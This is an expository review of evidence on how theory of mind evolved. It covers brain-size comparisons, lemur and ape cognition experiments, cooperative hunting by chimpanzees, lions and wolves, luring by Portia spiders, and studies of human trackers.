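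In *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and Shultz argue that the rival studies also ask the wrong question, because comparing diet with group size treats the way a species feeds its brain as a rival explanation for its size. In the social brain hypothesis, group life created the need for a larger brain, and richer food later supplied the energy for it. Every large-brained species would then need a good diet, so diet might predict brain size better than group size does, even if it wasn't the reason the brain grew. Similarly, a study of cars might find that fuel consumption predicts engine size better than the loads they pull do, even though manufacturers don't build big engines in order to burn petrol.

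This is a fair objection to DeCasien's conclusion, and her own second explanation of the fruit result allows for it. It also makes the social brain hypothesis harder to refute, because a strong link between brain size and diet no longer counts against it. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) tries to test the proposed sequence by comparing 31 pairs of related primates. As his theory predicts, he finds that brains grew relative to bodies in species that relied on large groups, rather than large bodies, for protection from predators, and that substantial brain growth was possible only with more fruit in the diet. But living species show only which traits occur together, so they cannot establish that the large groups came before the increase in fruit.

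The link between sociality and brain size is weaker outside primates. Chambers and colleagues found no support for it among 85 species of carnivore, and suggest that too few carnivores are social for the effect to appear. Only having fewer young per year was reliably associated with larger whole brains. Bears are solitary, but their brains have grown about as much over evolutionary time as those of dogs and their relatives.

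Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are an even clearer exception. Most live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat each other, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their body size. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They found larger brains in species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complicated, but no link between brain size and any measure of sociality. Social life is therefore not necessary for a large brain, though it may still help in some animals. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports a link between sociality and brain size within wild fish species. Comparing fish of the same species avoids the problem of ancestry, but living in company might also make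 an individual fish's brain grow. Basava and colleagues cite a recent review of many such studies, which found that sociality and cognitive ability tend to go together across species, within species and during development, although nearly all of that evidence comes from mammals and birds.

### What brain size reveals about modelling minds

Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size would not show how much of a larger brain is used to understand others. In *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, Healy and Rowe examined more than 50 such comparisons and questioned their basic assumption about what brain size means. Testing how well animals understand others is more direct.

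MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested ten animals from each of six lemur species in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*. Group size and brain size are unrelated in lemurs, so the study could separate their effects. In the social test, a lemur could try to steal food from either of two people, but lost the food if it chose the person who could see the food. In one version, one person had her back turned. In another, both stood sideways, but one had the food behind her head. In a third, both faced the lemur, one with a headband over her eyes and the other with a headband over her mouth.

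The lemurs chose the safe food 67.5% of the time when one person had her back turned and 62.1% when both stood sideways. With the headbands they scored 51.2%, no better than guessing. Species that live in larger groups did better overall, by about 1.65 percentage points for each additional member. Ring-tailed lemurs, with groups of nearly 16, scored 75%, and mongoose lemurs, with groups of three, scored 55%. Brain size did not predict the scores, and the species with relatively larger brains tended to do slightly worse.

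The second test required self-control. The lemurs had learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped it for a transparent one, so the animals had to resist reaching straight for the food and bumping into the plastic. Neither group size nor brain size predicted success. Larger groups were therefore associated with better social performance but not with better performance in general, which is the kind of specific result that would support a theory about social intelligence.

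The comparison covers only six species, and the result depends heavily on the ring-tailed lemurs. Without them, group size predicted performance only when one person had her back turned. The lemurs of each species also lived in groups typical of that species, so those from large groups may have had more practice. The cylinder test may also have involved social demands, since *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) links this kind of restraint to living in groups.

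The headband results are more relevant to theory of mind. If the lemurs had understood that people see with their eyes, they should have stolen from the person whose eyes were covered. They did not, which is consistent with following a rule about faces and bodies. The experiment therefore suggests that larger groups are associated with better behaviour-reading, at least in lemurs, but leaves open whether they are also associated with better mind-modelling.

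### Chimpanzees hunting monkeys

Chimpanzees are the best-known example of animals that seem to plan a hunt together. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, they hunt red colobus monkeys, which are lighter and escape along thin branches. Christophe Boesch, who studied the Taï chimpanzees from 1979, described hunters taking different roles. A driver follows the monkeys and keeps them moving in one direction. Blockers climb trees on either side to stop them turning away. A chaser moves in quickly to catch one, and an ambusher goes ahead to a tree the monkeys have not yet reached. In Boesch's account, a good ambusher has to foresee where the monkeys will go and how the other chimpanzees will change their course. Males begin to hunt at about ten and need about twenty years of practice to perform the hardest roles reliably.

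Tomasello and his collaborators proposed a simpler explanation. One chimpanzee starts chasing a monkey. The next sees that the direct route is taken and goes where the monkey might otherwise escape, because that is now his own best chance of catching it. A third takes the best position still free. To an observer they look like a driver, a blocker and an ambusher, but each is acting for himself and none needs to know what the others intend. Ian Gilby and colleagues reached a similarly modest conclusion from work at Gombe in Tanzania and Kanyawara in Uganda. Hunts there were more likely when certain keen males were present. Once these males had attacked and scattered the monkeys, others found it easier to join in.

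The forest may explain some of the difference between the sites. Taï has a high, continuous canopy, so a monkey has many escape routes and a lone hunter is at a disadvantage. Where trees are lower and further apart, a lone chimpanzee can more easily trap a monkey and gains less from hunting with partners.

*Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) reports on 143 hunts by two Taï groups that Boesch's early work had not covered. The chimpanzees caught a monkey in 56% of the hunts. Lone hunters succeeded 16% of the time, and hunters in groups 61%. Only about twenty of the hunts were solitary, so the 16% figure rests on roughly three catches, but success also rose with each additional hunter. Chimpanzees may be more willing to join a hunt when the monkeys are in a position that makes them easy to catch, which could explain some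 of this rise.

About half the hunts followed a patrol, in which the chimpanzees moved quietly and close together in search of monkeys, sometimes for hours. They caught something on 85% of the days with a patrol and 47% of the days without one. Much of this gap came from trying again after a failed first hunt, which they did on 86% of patrol days but only 10% of other days. A patrol may therefore reflect the chimpanzees' determination to get meat, and perhaps add to it, even if none of them has a plan for the chase.

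The strongest data are on sharing. Among adults that begged for meat, 97% of those that had hunted received some, compared with 70% of those that had only watched. Hunters did not beg longer than bystanders or harass the owner of the meat more often, and bystanders often reached the carcass first. This counts against the idea that the owner shares only to stop others from pestering him. The hunters' advantage gives each chimpanzee a reason to help even if he will probably not make the catch, though the incentive is limited because bystanders who beg still have a 70% chance of getting meat.

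Samuni and colleagues call hunting at Taï cooperative, meaning that taking part raises success and earns a reward. They did not examine whether the hunters coordinated their movements, so their figures do not settle the dispute over Boesch's roles. The figures may even make the simpler explanation more plausible. Driving is the hardest role to explain if every hunter only wants to make the catch, because the driver pushes monkeys towards someone else. But if drivers regularly get meat, a chimpanzee could learn to drive monkeys over twenty years of practice, just as simulated predators learned to chase and block when they shared the reward. To show that hunters model each other's minds, an observer would need cases in which a chimpanzee changed position because of what a partner had seen or failed to see, when the monkeys' movements gave him no reason to.

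### Wolves and lions

Lions, like chimpanzees, divide roles when they hunt. Philip Stander analysed 486 of their hunts in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Some lionesses, which he called wings, circled the prey and often began the attack. Others, which he called centres, waited and caught animals that fled from the wings. Each lioness tended to take the same position from one hunt to the next, and hunts were more likely to succeed when most of them were in their usual positions. The formation also changed with the prey and with which lions were present. If the roles Boesch described are evidence of theory of mind in chimpanzees, the roles Stander described should be evidence of it in lions, which few researchers would accept.

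In the Serengeti in the late 1960s, George Schaller found that lions hunting Thomson's gazelles succeeded about 15% of the time alone and about 31% in pairs, while larger groups did little better than pairs. On Isle Royale in Lake Superior, David Mech watched wolves confront 77 moose and kill only six, or 8%. The chimpanzees' much higher success rate doesn't show that they coordinate better, because moose can kick wolves to death and colobus monkeys pose no such danger to chimpanzees.

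Daniel MacNulty and colleagues found that Yellowstone wolves hunting elk were no more successful in groups larger than about four. Additional wolves seemed to hold back and leave the risk to others. Against bison, which are much harder to kill, success kept rising up to a group size of nine to thirteen. The wolves apparently put in more effort when the others could not manage without them, as one would expect in a stag hunt. A wolf could behave this way by responding to the size of the prey and the progress of the attack, without any idea of what its packmates want.

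### Deception with a tiny brain

Moser and colleagues' theory gives the main role to luring prey, so it matters how much thinking luring takes. The *Portia* spiders that fake vibrations on their victims' webs are about a centimetre long, with a brain that would fit on the head of a pin. Many of the victims see poorly and identify what is in their web by feeling it shake. *Portia* plucks the silk with its legs and mouthparts in a way that can resemble a trapped insect. If the web's owner charges too fast, it may eat *Portia*, so a good signal brings the prey close without provoking an all-out attack.

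Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox found that *Portia* manages this largely by trial and error. The spider tries different signals until one makes the prey move in a useful way, then repeats that one. If the prey stops responding, the spider varies the signal again. For some common prey, *Portia* starts with a particular signal. Spiders from one place in Queensland lured females of another jumping spider out of their nests by imitating the vibrations of a courting male, but *Portia* from a nearby place where that prey did not live failed to lure them.

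The prey comes to believe something false, if a spider can believe anything, but *Portia* doesn't have to know that. It needs a supply of signals, a way to tell whether the prey has moved closer and a tendency to repeat what works. This behaviour-reading is enough to deceive many kinds of prey, including some the species has probably never met. *Portia* can also do a good deal of spatial planning with its minute brain. It can make long detours to reach a spider it has seen, even when the route takes the prey out of sight for a while.

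Theory of mind might still make a hunter better at deceiving prey. A hunter who understands that a doe comes to a bleat because she wants to protect her fawn can predict that the call will work only in the fawning season, and less well if she can see her fawn. *Portia* would have to learn both facts by trial and error. But a human hunter could also learn them from experience or from his father. Luring would therefore have favoured theory of mind mainly if hunters often had to invent a new lure and get it right the first time.

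### Predation as a cause of intelligence

*Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution* (Wooster, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim from luring to all predation. Under its Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis, predators and prey are in an arms race. Prey that notice, remember and anticipate danger survive, which favours predators that are better at finding and outwitting them, and this in turn favours still cleverer prey. Wooster and colleagues think this could account for variation in cognitive ability that neither social life nor foraging explains. They predict the greatest ability in predators with many kinds of prey, in prey with many kinds of predator, and in animals that hunt in groups.

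There is fairly good evidence that predation favours intelligence in prey. High predation leads to larger brains in guppies, and female guppies with larger brains assess predators faster. Grey mouse lemurs that score well on problem-solving and memory tests live longer in the wild, where predators are the main cause of death. Pheasants with better spatial memory are better at avoiding predators. Mammals with armour or spines, which have less need to outwit an attacker, tend to have smaller brains.

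Wooster and colleagues know of no study that has tested how a predator's cognitive abilities affect its success at hunting. That is a serious gap for explanations of human intelligence based on hunting. Predators are probably also under less pressure than prey, since a gazelle that loses the contest dies, while a lion only misses a meal. If so, the theory gives more reason to expect clever prey than clever hunters. The abilities in these studies are mostly memory, quick reactions and learning, which help an animal know where the danger is but are little evidence of whether it understands what the predator sees or wants.

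Flinn and colleagues' objection to hunting theories applies here too, since nearly every animal hunts or avoids hunters and hardly any have become highly intelligent. But this is only weak evidence that predation played no part. If intense predation raised a lineage's chance of evolving human-level intelligence tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, then 9,999 of every 10,000 heavily hunted lineages would still fail to evolve it. Nearly all of them would also fail if predation had no effect, so the rarity of intelligence among them barely favours either view.

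Still, animals have many defences against predators that take fewer resources than a bigger brain, such as running faster, growing spines, hiding or tasting bad. A commenter on Hoffman's essay *Predation as Payment for Criticism* adds that a prey animal often needs only to outrun its neighbour, which favours speed, or tripping the neighbour, rather than a better understanding of lions. Hominins may have evolved bigger brains because they could not outrun a leopard, had no armour, and had free hands to put clever ideas to use.

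Wooster and colleagues predict that middle-ranking predators will be cleverer than similar predators at the top of the food chain, because they have to avoid larger animals as well as hunt smaller ones. Early *Homo* was a middle-ranking predator. Biologists could test the prediction in the dog family by comparing living species that larger carnivores regularly kill with those that larger carnivores rarely threaten. If the middle-ranking species were no better at solving problems, the case for predation as a cause of hominin intelligence would lose one of its main supports.

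## Experiments with apes and children

Psychologists can also compare species by giving them the same problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from starting school, so lessons in reading and arithmetic could not explain any lead they had over the apes.

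If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should lead by about the same margin on every kind of task. Herrmann and colleagues favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of what they know. If so, there should be an age at which children do no better than apes on tasks involving objects but already do much better on social tasks.

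### Sixteen tasks for three species

Ten of the tasks concerned objects. For example, participants had to track a reward under one of three cups while the tester moved the cups, choose the larger of two amounts, work out from a rattle which cup held food, and use a stick to pull in a reward. Six tasks were social. Participants had to open a tube after watching someone else do it, find food by following a look or a pointing finger, point out food to a helper, get the attention of a person facing the wrong way, follow a person's gaze, and choose between two cups after watching a person try and fail to open one of them.

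| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All object tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

These scores became central evidence because they separate two kinds of thinking in the same individuals. Children only matched chimpanzees at tracking cups but scored twice as high on social tasks, which suggests that human intelligence is not just a general increase in ape intelligence.

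However, the tie on objects depends partly on one task. The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes and tools. For example, when the rattle of food in a cup was the clue to where it was hidden, the children chose correctly 85% of the time and the chimpanzees 61%. The chimpanzees caught up on the fourth task, in which 74% of them used a stick to pull in a reward, compared with only 23% of the children. Each participant had just one try at this. Without the stick task, the children average 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including thoughts and wishes. They suggest that this understanding arose for dealing with minds and later spread to objects, but the scores fit the opposite order just as well.

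The social gap is uneven too. The tube-opening task made up a third of the social score. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The two tasks labelled "theory of mind" were following a gaze and recognizing a failed attempt. None of the sixteen tasks compared a partner who knew something with one who did not.

### Were the apes at a disadvantage?

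All the testers were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to deal with another species. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between human partners and partners of the animal's own species. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and things. The children were the shyest, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks.

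Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) raise a stronger objection, about upbringing, in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. Two-year-olds have spent their lives among people who point at things, hand them things and show them how things work, and most captive apes have not. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, while the other apes lowered the average. Two animals are weak evidence, but the objection is serious because it predicts the pattern of results in the battery. An ape can follow a nut hidden under a cup without a human upbringing, but it may need one to understand that a person who points is trying to help. Unfamiliarity with human habits would then lower its scores on social tasks but not on object tasks.

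Leavens and colleagues also object that none of the apes, aged 3 to 21, was the same age as the children, and that researchers test apes in cages and children outside them. The cage probably matters less here than in other studies, because the children in the battery also sat behind a plastic window. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites evidence that dogs follow pointing less well through a barrier, while young children got nearly everything right with or without one.

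Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the same battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial tasks and tool use but at none of the social tasks. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that social intelligence may have changed little between monkeys and apes and then grown quickly in humans, or that the tasks may have been designed so closely around human skills that they miss much of what other primates can do.

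A study of parrots makes the second explanation more likely. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes how 37 parrots of four species matched chimpanzees on the social tasks, although the parrots often scored no better than chance across the battery. If parrots can match chimpanzees with scores near chance, the social tasks probably capture little of what chimpanzees know about one another. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* adds that researchers rarely check whether tests like these measure the intended ability, or whether an animal would score similarly if retested.

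### What a rival can see

Apes have looked more capable in tests that rely less on human customs. In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees gestured to a person with a blindfold over his eyes as readily as to one with it on his forehead, much as the lemurs failed to choose between the two headbands. In 1997, Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that any nonhuman primate understood mental states. Tomasello explains what has since changed his mind in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022).

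Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food from opposite sides of a room. One piece lay in the open, and the other behind a small barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. A high-ranking chimpanzee takes all the food it can see. The low-ranking chimpanzees went mostly for the piece behind the barrier, and they did so as often in early trials as in later ones, so they had not learned to do this during the experiment. To check that they were not just reacting to their rival's movements, the experimenters gave the low-ranking chimpanzees a short head start and, in one version, closed the rival's door before they chose. They still preferred the piece behind the barrier. When the barrier was transparent, they had no preference.

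Povinelli answers such results with the general argument that a chimpanzee must notice something observable, such as a clear line between a rival's face and the food, before it can judge that the rival sees the food. The chimpanzee can use the clear line alone to predict that the rival will take the food, without also having to think that the rival sees it. A head start doesn't rule this out, because the line was there before either animal moved.

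Later experiments tested whether chimpanzees consider what a rival saw earlier. Low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a high-ranking rival had not watched someone hide. If the experimenters replaced the rival after the hiding with another high-ranking chimpanzee that had seen nothing, the low-ranking chimpanzees went for the food whatever the first rival had seen. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees simply avoid any food that a competitor has looked at. A chimpanzee and a competitor took turns to choose among three buckets, two of which held food. Both had watched someone fill one bucket, but only the chimpanzee had watched someone fill the other. If the competitor chose first, out of view, the chimpanzee avoided the bucket that both had seen filled, presumably because it expected to find it empty. If the chimpanzee chose first, it had no preference, so it was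 not simply avoiding food that the competitor had looked at.

A behaviour-reader could pass all these tests with the rule that others go for food they were facing when it disappeared, but other results need other rules. When chimpanzees competed with a human for food, they reached for it through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one in which he could have seen their arm. The same animals chose a silent approach over a noisy one when he was distracted. Chimpanzees also waited patiently when a person tried and failed to give them food, but grew frustrated when he teased them with it, although the movements were similar. Someone can invent a rule for each result afterwards, but the single assumption that chimpanzees keep track of what others perceive, know and want explains all of them and would have predicted the later ones. This makes it the better explanation, even though none of these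 experiments alone rules out behaviour-reading.

### Pointing for an ignorant partner

A chimpanzee could pass these tests by registering what a rival is aware of, without understanding that a rival can be ignorant. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether three male bonobos understand ignorance by giving them a reason to inform someone. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. Its human partner sat behind a barrier, which in only some trials had a window that let him see where the food went. The partner then spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. If he found the food, the bonobo got it.

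Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo pointed were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not been able to see the food being hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner. One of them, Nyota, pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not just reaching for the food. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that the study was valuable, though she would have liked more animals. She noted that at least two of the three showed the effect.

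Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, offer a simpler explanation. A prisoner who could see the key lying outside his window would bang on the window and point for any passing stranger, without any idea of what the stranger knew. Similarly, a bonobo may stay still when it can tell that its partner will find the food, and point whenever it has no idea what he will do. A bonobo that understood ignorance would expect an ignorant person to do particular things, such as search, and would be surprised if he picked the right hiding place out of fifty at the first attempt. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye accept that their experiment cannot rule out this explanation and support the proposed test for such expectations.

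*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) explains the pointing without mind-modelling. Before the test, the bonobos had learned that a partner who watched the hiding would produce the food even if they did nothing. In the trials without a window, doing nothing got them the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, but this does not address what they had learned before it. In Tauzin's own experiments, which had more participants and no practice, human infants adjusted their pointing to what a partner did not know, but apes did not.

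### False beliefs and pretend juice

In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested whether apes understand false belief by tracking their eyes as they watched films. In one film, a man saw a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. He went away, and the figure left. When the man came back to look for it, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the figure, although they knew it had gone.

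An ape could make the same glance by following a rule that people search where they last saw something. In 2019 the group therefore used a barrier that looked the same from a distance whether it was opaque or see-through, and let apes find out up close which kind they had. Only apes that had learned it was opaque expected a man behind it to search mistakenly where he had last seen the object. The test follows the logic of Heyes's goggles, and its result is much harder to explain by behaviour-reading, because the man in the film behaved identically either way.

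Tomasello is still not persuaded. He argues that an ape's glance does not show that it is comparing the man's view with reality, and that apes have consistently failed when they had to act on someone's false belief. Townrow and Krupenye cite an apparent exception, a 2017 experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues in which apes distinguished true from false beliefs while helping a person. The evidence that apes understand what others see and know is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they understand false belief.

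To understand a false belief, an animal has to keep in mind a situation that it knows is not real. In February 2026, Amalia Bastos and Krupenye reported that a bonobo named Kanzi could do this with pretend objects. According to *a bonobo tracks imaginary juice*, he kept track of imaginary juice and told real grapes from pretend ones. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, a specialist in animal cognition, told Science Media Centre Spain that this was some of the clearest experimental evidence of the ability in a nonhuman species. The finding removes one reason for doubting that apes could understand false belief, but an animal can follow pretend juice without attributing a thought to anybody.

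Kanzi was also an exceptional bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. He was one of the three bonobos in the pointing experiment, and *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports on him alone because the researchers gave up training four other bonobos for its task. Much of the recent evidence about bonobos thus comes from one individual with a very unusual upbringing. His results show what a bonobo can do, but they may not be typical of the species.

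### Acting alongside and acting together

An ape could understand a great deal about its companions and still use that understanding only for its own ends. Tomasello therefore distinguishes acting alongside someone from acting with a shared intention. Two strangers who walk down the same street to a bus stop act alongside each other. Two friends who walk there together share an intention. Each intends for both of them to get there and knows that the other does too, and if one stops to tie a shoelace, the other waits. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees hunting monkeys act alongside each other, without a shared intention.

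Alicia Melis and colleagues found that chimpanzees preferred a partner they had succeeded with before to one they had had trouble with. In another of their experiments, two chimpanzees could bring a platform of food within reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. Pairs often succeeded when each animal had its own pile of food. When all the food was in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, the other lost interest, and cooperation broke down. Pairs that tolerated each other around food did better. Tomasello and colleagues report that three-year-old children cooperated readily on the same task with either arrangement.

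Children also take into account how they got a reward. In an experiment by Katharina Hamann and colleagues, three-year-olds shared more equally after working together than after working separately or doing no work. Chimpanzees let their partners take equally little in every case. Laboratory experiments may underestimate chimpanzees, though, since wild chimpanzees at Taï that had joined a hunt got meat more often than those that had only watched. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* reports that bonobos more often refused to exchange tokens for food when a partner received better food. But they could object to getting worse food without wanting to give others a fair share.

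The most direct sign of a shared intention is how one participant responds when the other stops. Felix Warneken and colleagues had an adult stop in the middle of a game. Children under two tried to bring the adult back. Young chimpanzees did not. According to *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, they invented a version of the game they could play alone. Leavens and colleagues list the samples as 32 children and three chimpanzees, so the contrast depends on very few apes.

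Later results are more favourable to apes. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* reports that nine of 13 adult bonobos tried to restart a game the first time their human partner stopped, and 11 tried at least once. They used actions from the game in 28 of the 29 attempts, but signalled to the partner in only 13. A bonobo that wanted the game to continue would behave like this whether or not it thought of the game as a shared activity.

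The clearest contrast between children and apes may be in why they communicate. MacLean (2016), in *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, notes that from around their first birthday, children point at things just to share their interest in them. Apes can learn to point, but they do it to get something. He concludes that human culture depends on combining an understanding of other minds with a wish to cooperate. This is some support for theories in which cooperative partners mattered most, since a hunter who only wanted to outwit prey or rivals would have no use for sharing an interest.

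### Upbringing, date and cause

By the age of two or three, children communicate and share in ways that apes seldom do, but by then they have also had years of human company. MacLean cites cross-cultural studies in which children's understanding of other minds develops at about the same age in very different societies. That suggests an inherited basis, though children everywhere grow up among people who talk to them. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that human infants follow a gaze in simple situations by six months and chimpanzees by 13 months. Infants attribute goals to a reaching hand by six months, while apes develop similar skills only after two or three years, whether or not humans raise them, so upbringing cannot explain the whole difference.

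Inheritance may contribute to human social skills indirectly. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, summarizes a hypothesis by Kliesch about the helplessness of human babies. A young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, whereas a human baby is alert but cannot move about, so it watches its caregivers and learns about the world through them. If this is right, selection need not have built each social skill separately, because slow physical development would have put babies in a position to learn many of them.

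The experiments also do not show when the difference between humans and apes arose. They use living apes to represent an ancestor from about six million years ago, so the difference could have arisen at any time since. Herrmann and colleagues thought that the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its brain grew in a more chimpanzee-like way and there are few signs of cultural differences between its groups. Five years later, Tomasello, Herrmann and others placed the first step towards human cooperation at around two million years ago.

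The experiments also don't show that hunting was the cause. Herrmann and colleagues mention collaborative hunting or gathering only as one hypothesis. MacLean discusses another, in which selection against aggression came first. When breeders selected foxes for tameness, the foxes also became more responsive to cooperative signals from people, apparently as a side effect. Bonobos are less aggressive than chimpanzees, and *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) found that bonobos were better at theory-of-mind tasks, while chimpanzees were better with tools. If hominins went through a similar change of temperament, they could have become better at understanding one another before they began hunting big game, and then used that ability to hunt.

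### Understanding other species

Hardly any experiments test how well people predict what animals of other species will do, although hunters need this ability. More experiments have tested apes' understanding of other species, mostly by accident, because apes' partners and competitors in the laboratory are usually human. *Шимпанзе наделили агентностью виртуальных животных* (Петрова, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo chased a pig or boar on a screen. Their rival was a virtual monkey, a pyramid or a cube. The chimpanzees banged on the rival's image, gestured or called in 20–25% of trials with a monkey, compared with 2–4% of trials with a shape. It made no difference whether the rival moved, so they seem to have recognized an animal by its looks. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what the rival would do.

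The competitions with humans provide more relevant evidence. Chimpanzees took account of what a person could see and hear, although their ancestors did not live by hunting people. They may have learned some of this from their keepers, but the result suggests that an ability that evolved among companions can extend to another species without being selected for that purpose. To find out whether hunting added anything to the human ability, researchers could show people films in which an antelope either has or has not noticed a predator, and ask where it will go next. If people with no experience of wild animals were as quick and accurate with antelope as with other people, that would suggest that selection had prepared them for prey as well as for companions.

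## Field studies of human hunters

A tracker has to predict what an animal will do, and he soon finds out whether he was right. In *The Origin of Science*, Liebenberg (2021) describes how a hunter named !Nam!kabe, in the central Kalahari, followed tracks that a lone wildebeest had made the evening before. Trampled ground showed where the animal had slept, so the tracks leading away from it dated from that morning. They ran straight, which suggested that the wildebeest was going somewhere in particular. Further on, !Nam!kabe found prints that the same animal had made on earlier days, and concluded that this was its feeding ground. By then it was about midday, when a wildebeest is likely to be resting in the shade. He moved forward quietly and found it under a tree nearby.

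### From footprint to prediction

Reading a footprint is mostly reasoning about objects. Strong wind soon blurs a print in sand, so a sharp one is fresh. If a nocturnal animal has walked over a print, the print dates from before or during the night. A tracker needs to know a lot about animals to use such clues, but he doesn't need to work out what they are thinking.

A hunter can judge an animal's condition from its behaviour. Liebenberg explains in his 2006 paper on persistence hunting that as an antelope tires, its stride shortens, it kicks up more sand and it stops to rest more often. Anyone who has followed enough tired antelope can learn this pattern without imagining how they feel.

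Working out an animal's aim seems to take more. Karel Kleinman, a ranger and expert tracker, examined the tracks of a male lion that had got up, trotted up a dune, stood still and then trotted off steadily in one direction. A hunting lion would have moved stealthily, so Kleinman decided this one had heard a female. He drove around the dunes to where he thought it was going, found its tracks again and followed them to a place where two males had fought over a female. Kleinman was attributing a perception and a desire to the lion. But a tracker who had seen this pattern several times could have predicted the meeting from a rule about male lions that stop and then trot.

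Tracks sometimes fit two motives equally well. Shaw-Williams (2011), in *The Triggering Track-ways Theory*, recalls walking out of a wood on snowshoes at twelve and climbing a hill. When he came back down, he found that a large cougar had followed his trail into the open and then returned to the trees. It might have been checking that he had gone, or it might have been hunting him and given up. He came up with both explanations by modelling the cougar's mind, but chose between them using what he knew about how cougars usually behave. Although he had vividly imagined the hunt, he rejected it because cougars very rarely attack people.

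Liebenberg distinguishes two ways of working out where a trail goes next. A systematic tracker follows the visible signs and expects only what he has known to happen before, so behaviour-reading is enough. A speculative tracker leaves the trail and looks for prints further ahead, where he would have gone if he were the animal. On hard, rocky ground this may be the only way to catch up. Often the prediction depends more on the land than on the animal's mind, because there is only one gap in the bushes or one waterhole ahead. Mind-modelling is more useful when something unexpected happens, for example when an antelope on its way to water smells lions and heads for a different waterhole.

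The tracker then checks whether the prints are where he expected. If they are, he was right about the route, but he may still be wrong about the animal's reasons. The /Gwi of the Kalahari believe that animals act rationally and follow customs that earlier members of their species invented. They sort individual animals into more than 18 types, such as cowardly or conceited, and use these types to predict what each will do. European zoologists would explain the animals' behavior differently, yet the /Gwi account is accurate enough for planning hunts.

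Formal tests of trackers have covered only the earlier steps. Lenssen-Erz and Pastoors (2021), in *Reading Spoor*, cite one in which San trackers were 98% accurate about an animal's species, sex and age class and the age of its tracks. In another, Inuit hunters who read polar bear tracks agreed with one another 74% of the time. Neither test covered what an animal had wanted or where it went next. The evidence on those points is mostly stories like those of the wildebeest and the lion, and people are more likely to retell a success than a failure. Liebenberg also reports a prediction that nobody checked. Four hunters were evenly divided over whether some old droppings came from a gemsbok (a kind of oryx) or a hartebeest, but !Nam!kabe still described where the animal had come from, where it had fed and where it had gone next. Researchers could count how often such predictions come true and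 compare trackers' success with that of simple rules about water, shade and food.

### Did people first track one another?

Shaw-Williams (2013), in *The Social Trackways Theory of the Evolution of Human Cognition*, argues that our ancestors read human tracks before those of other animals. Other land predators follow scent, and chimpanzees ignore footprints even when hunting other chimpanzees. A scent gets stronger as the follower gets closer, which encourages the follower to continue, but footprints offer no such encouragement. Shaw-Williams thinks hominins could only have begun tracking with their companions' footprints, because a familiar footprint is reassuring in itself to someone who is lost.

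In his account, hominins who foraged in marshes first stepped in one another's prints to avoid getting stuck. Later they followed old prints back to the group. Many of the prints were their own, and retracing these reminded them of what they had been doing at the time. This favoured individuals who could imagine themselves, and then others, in another place and time. Trackers came to need theory of mind to find a lost trail again, because a frightened animal heads for cover while a relaxed one wanders and feeds.

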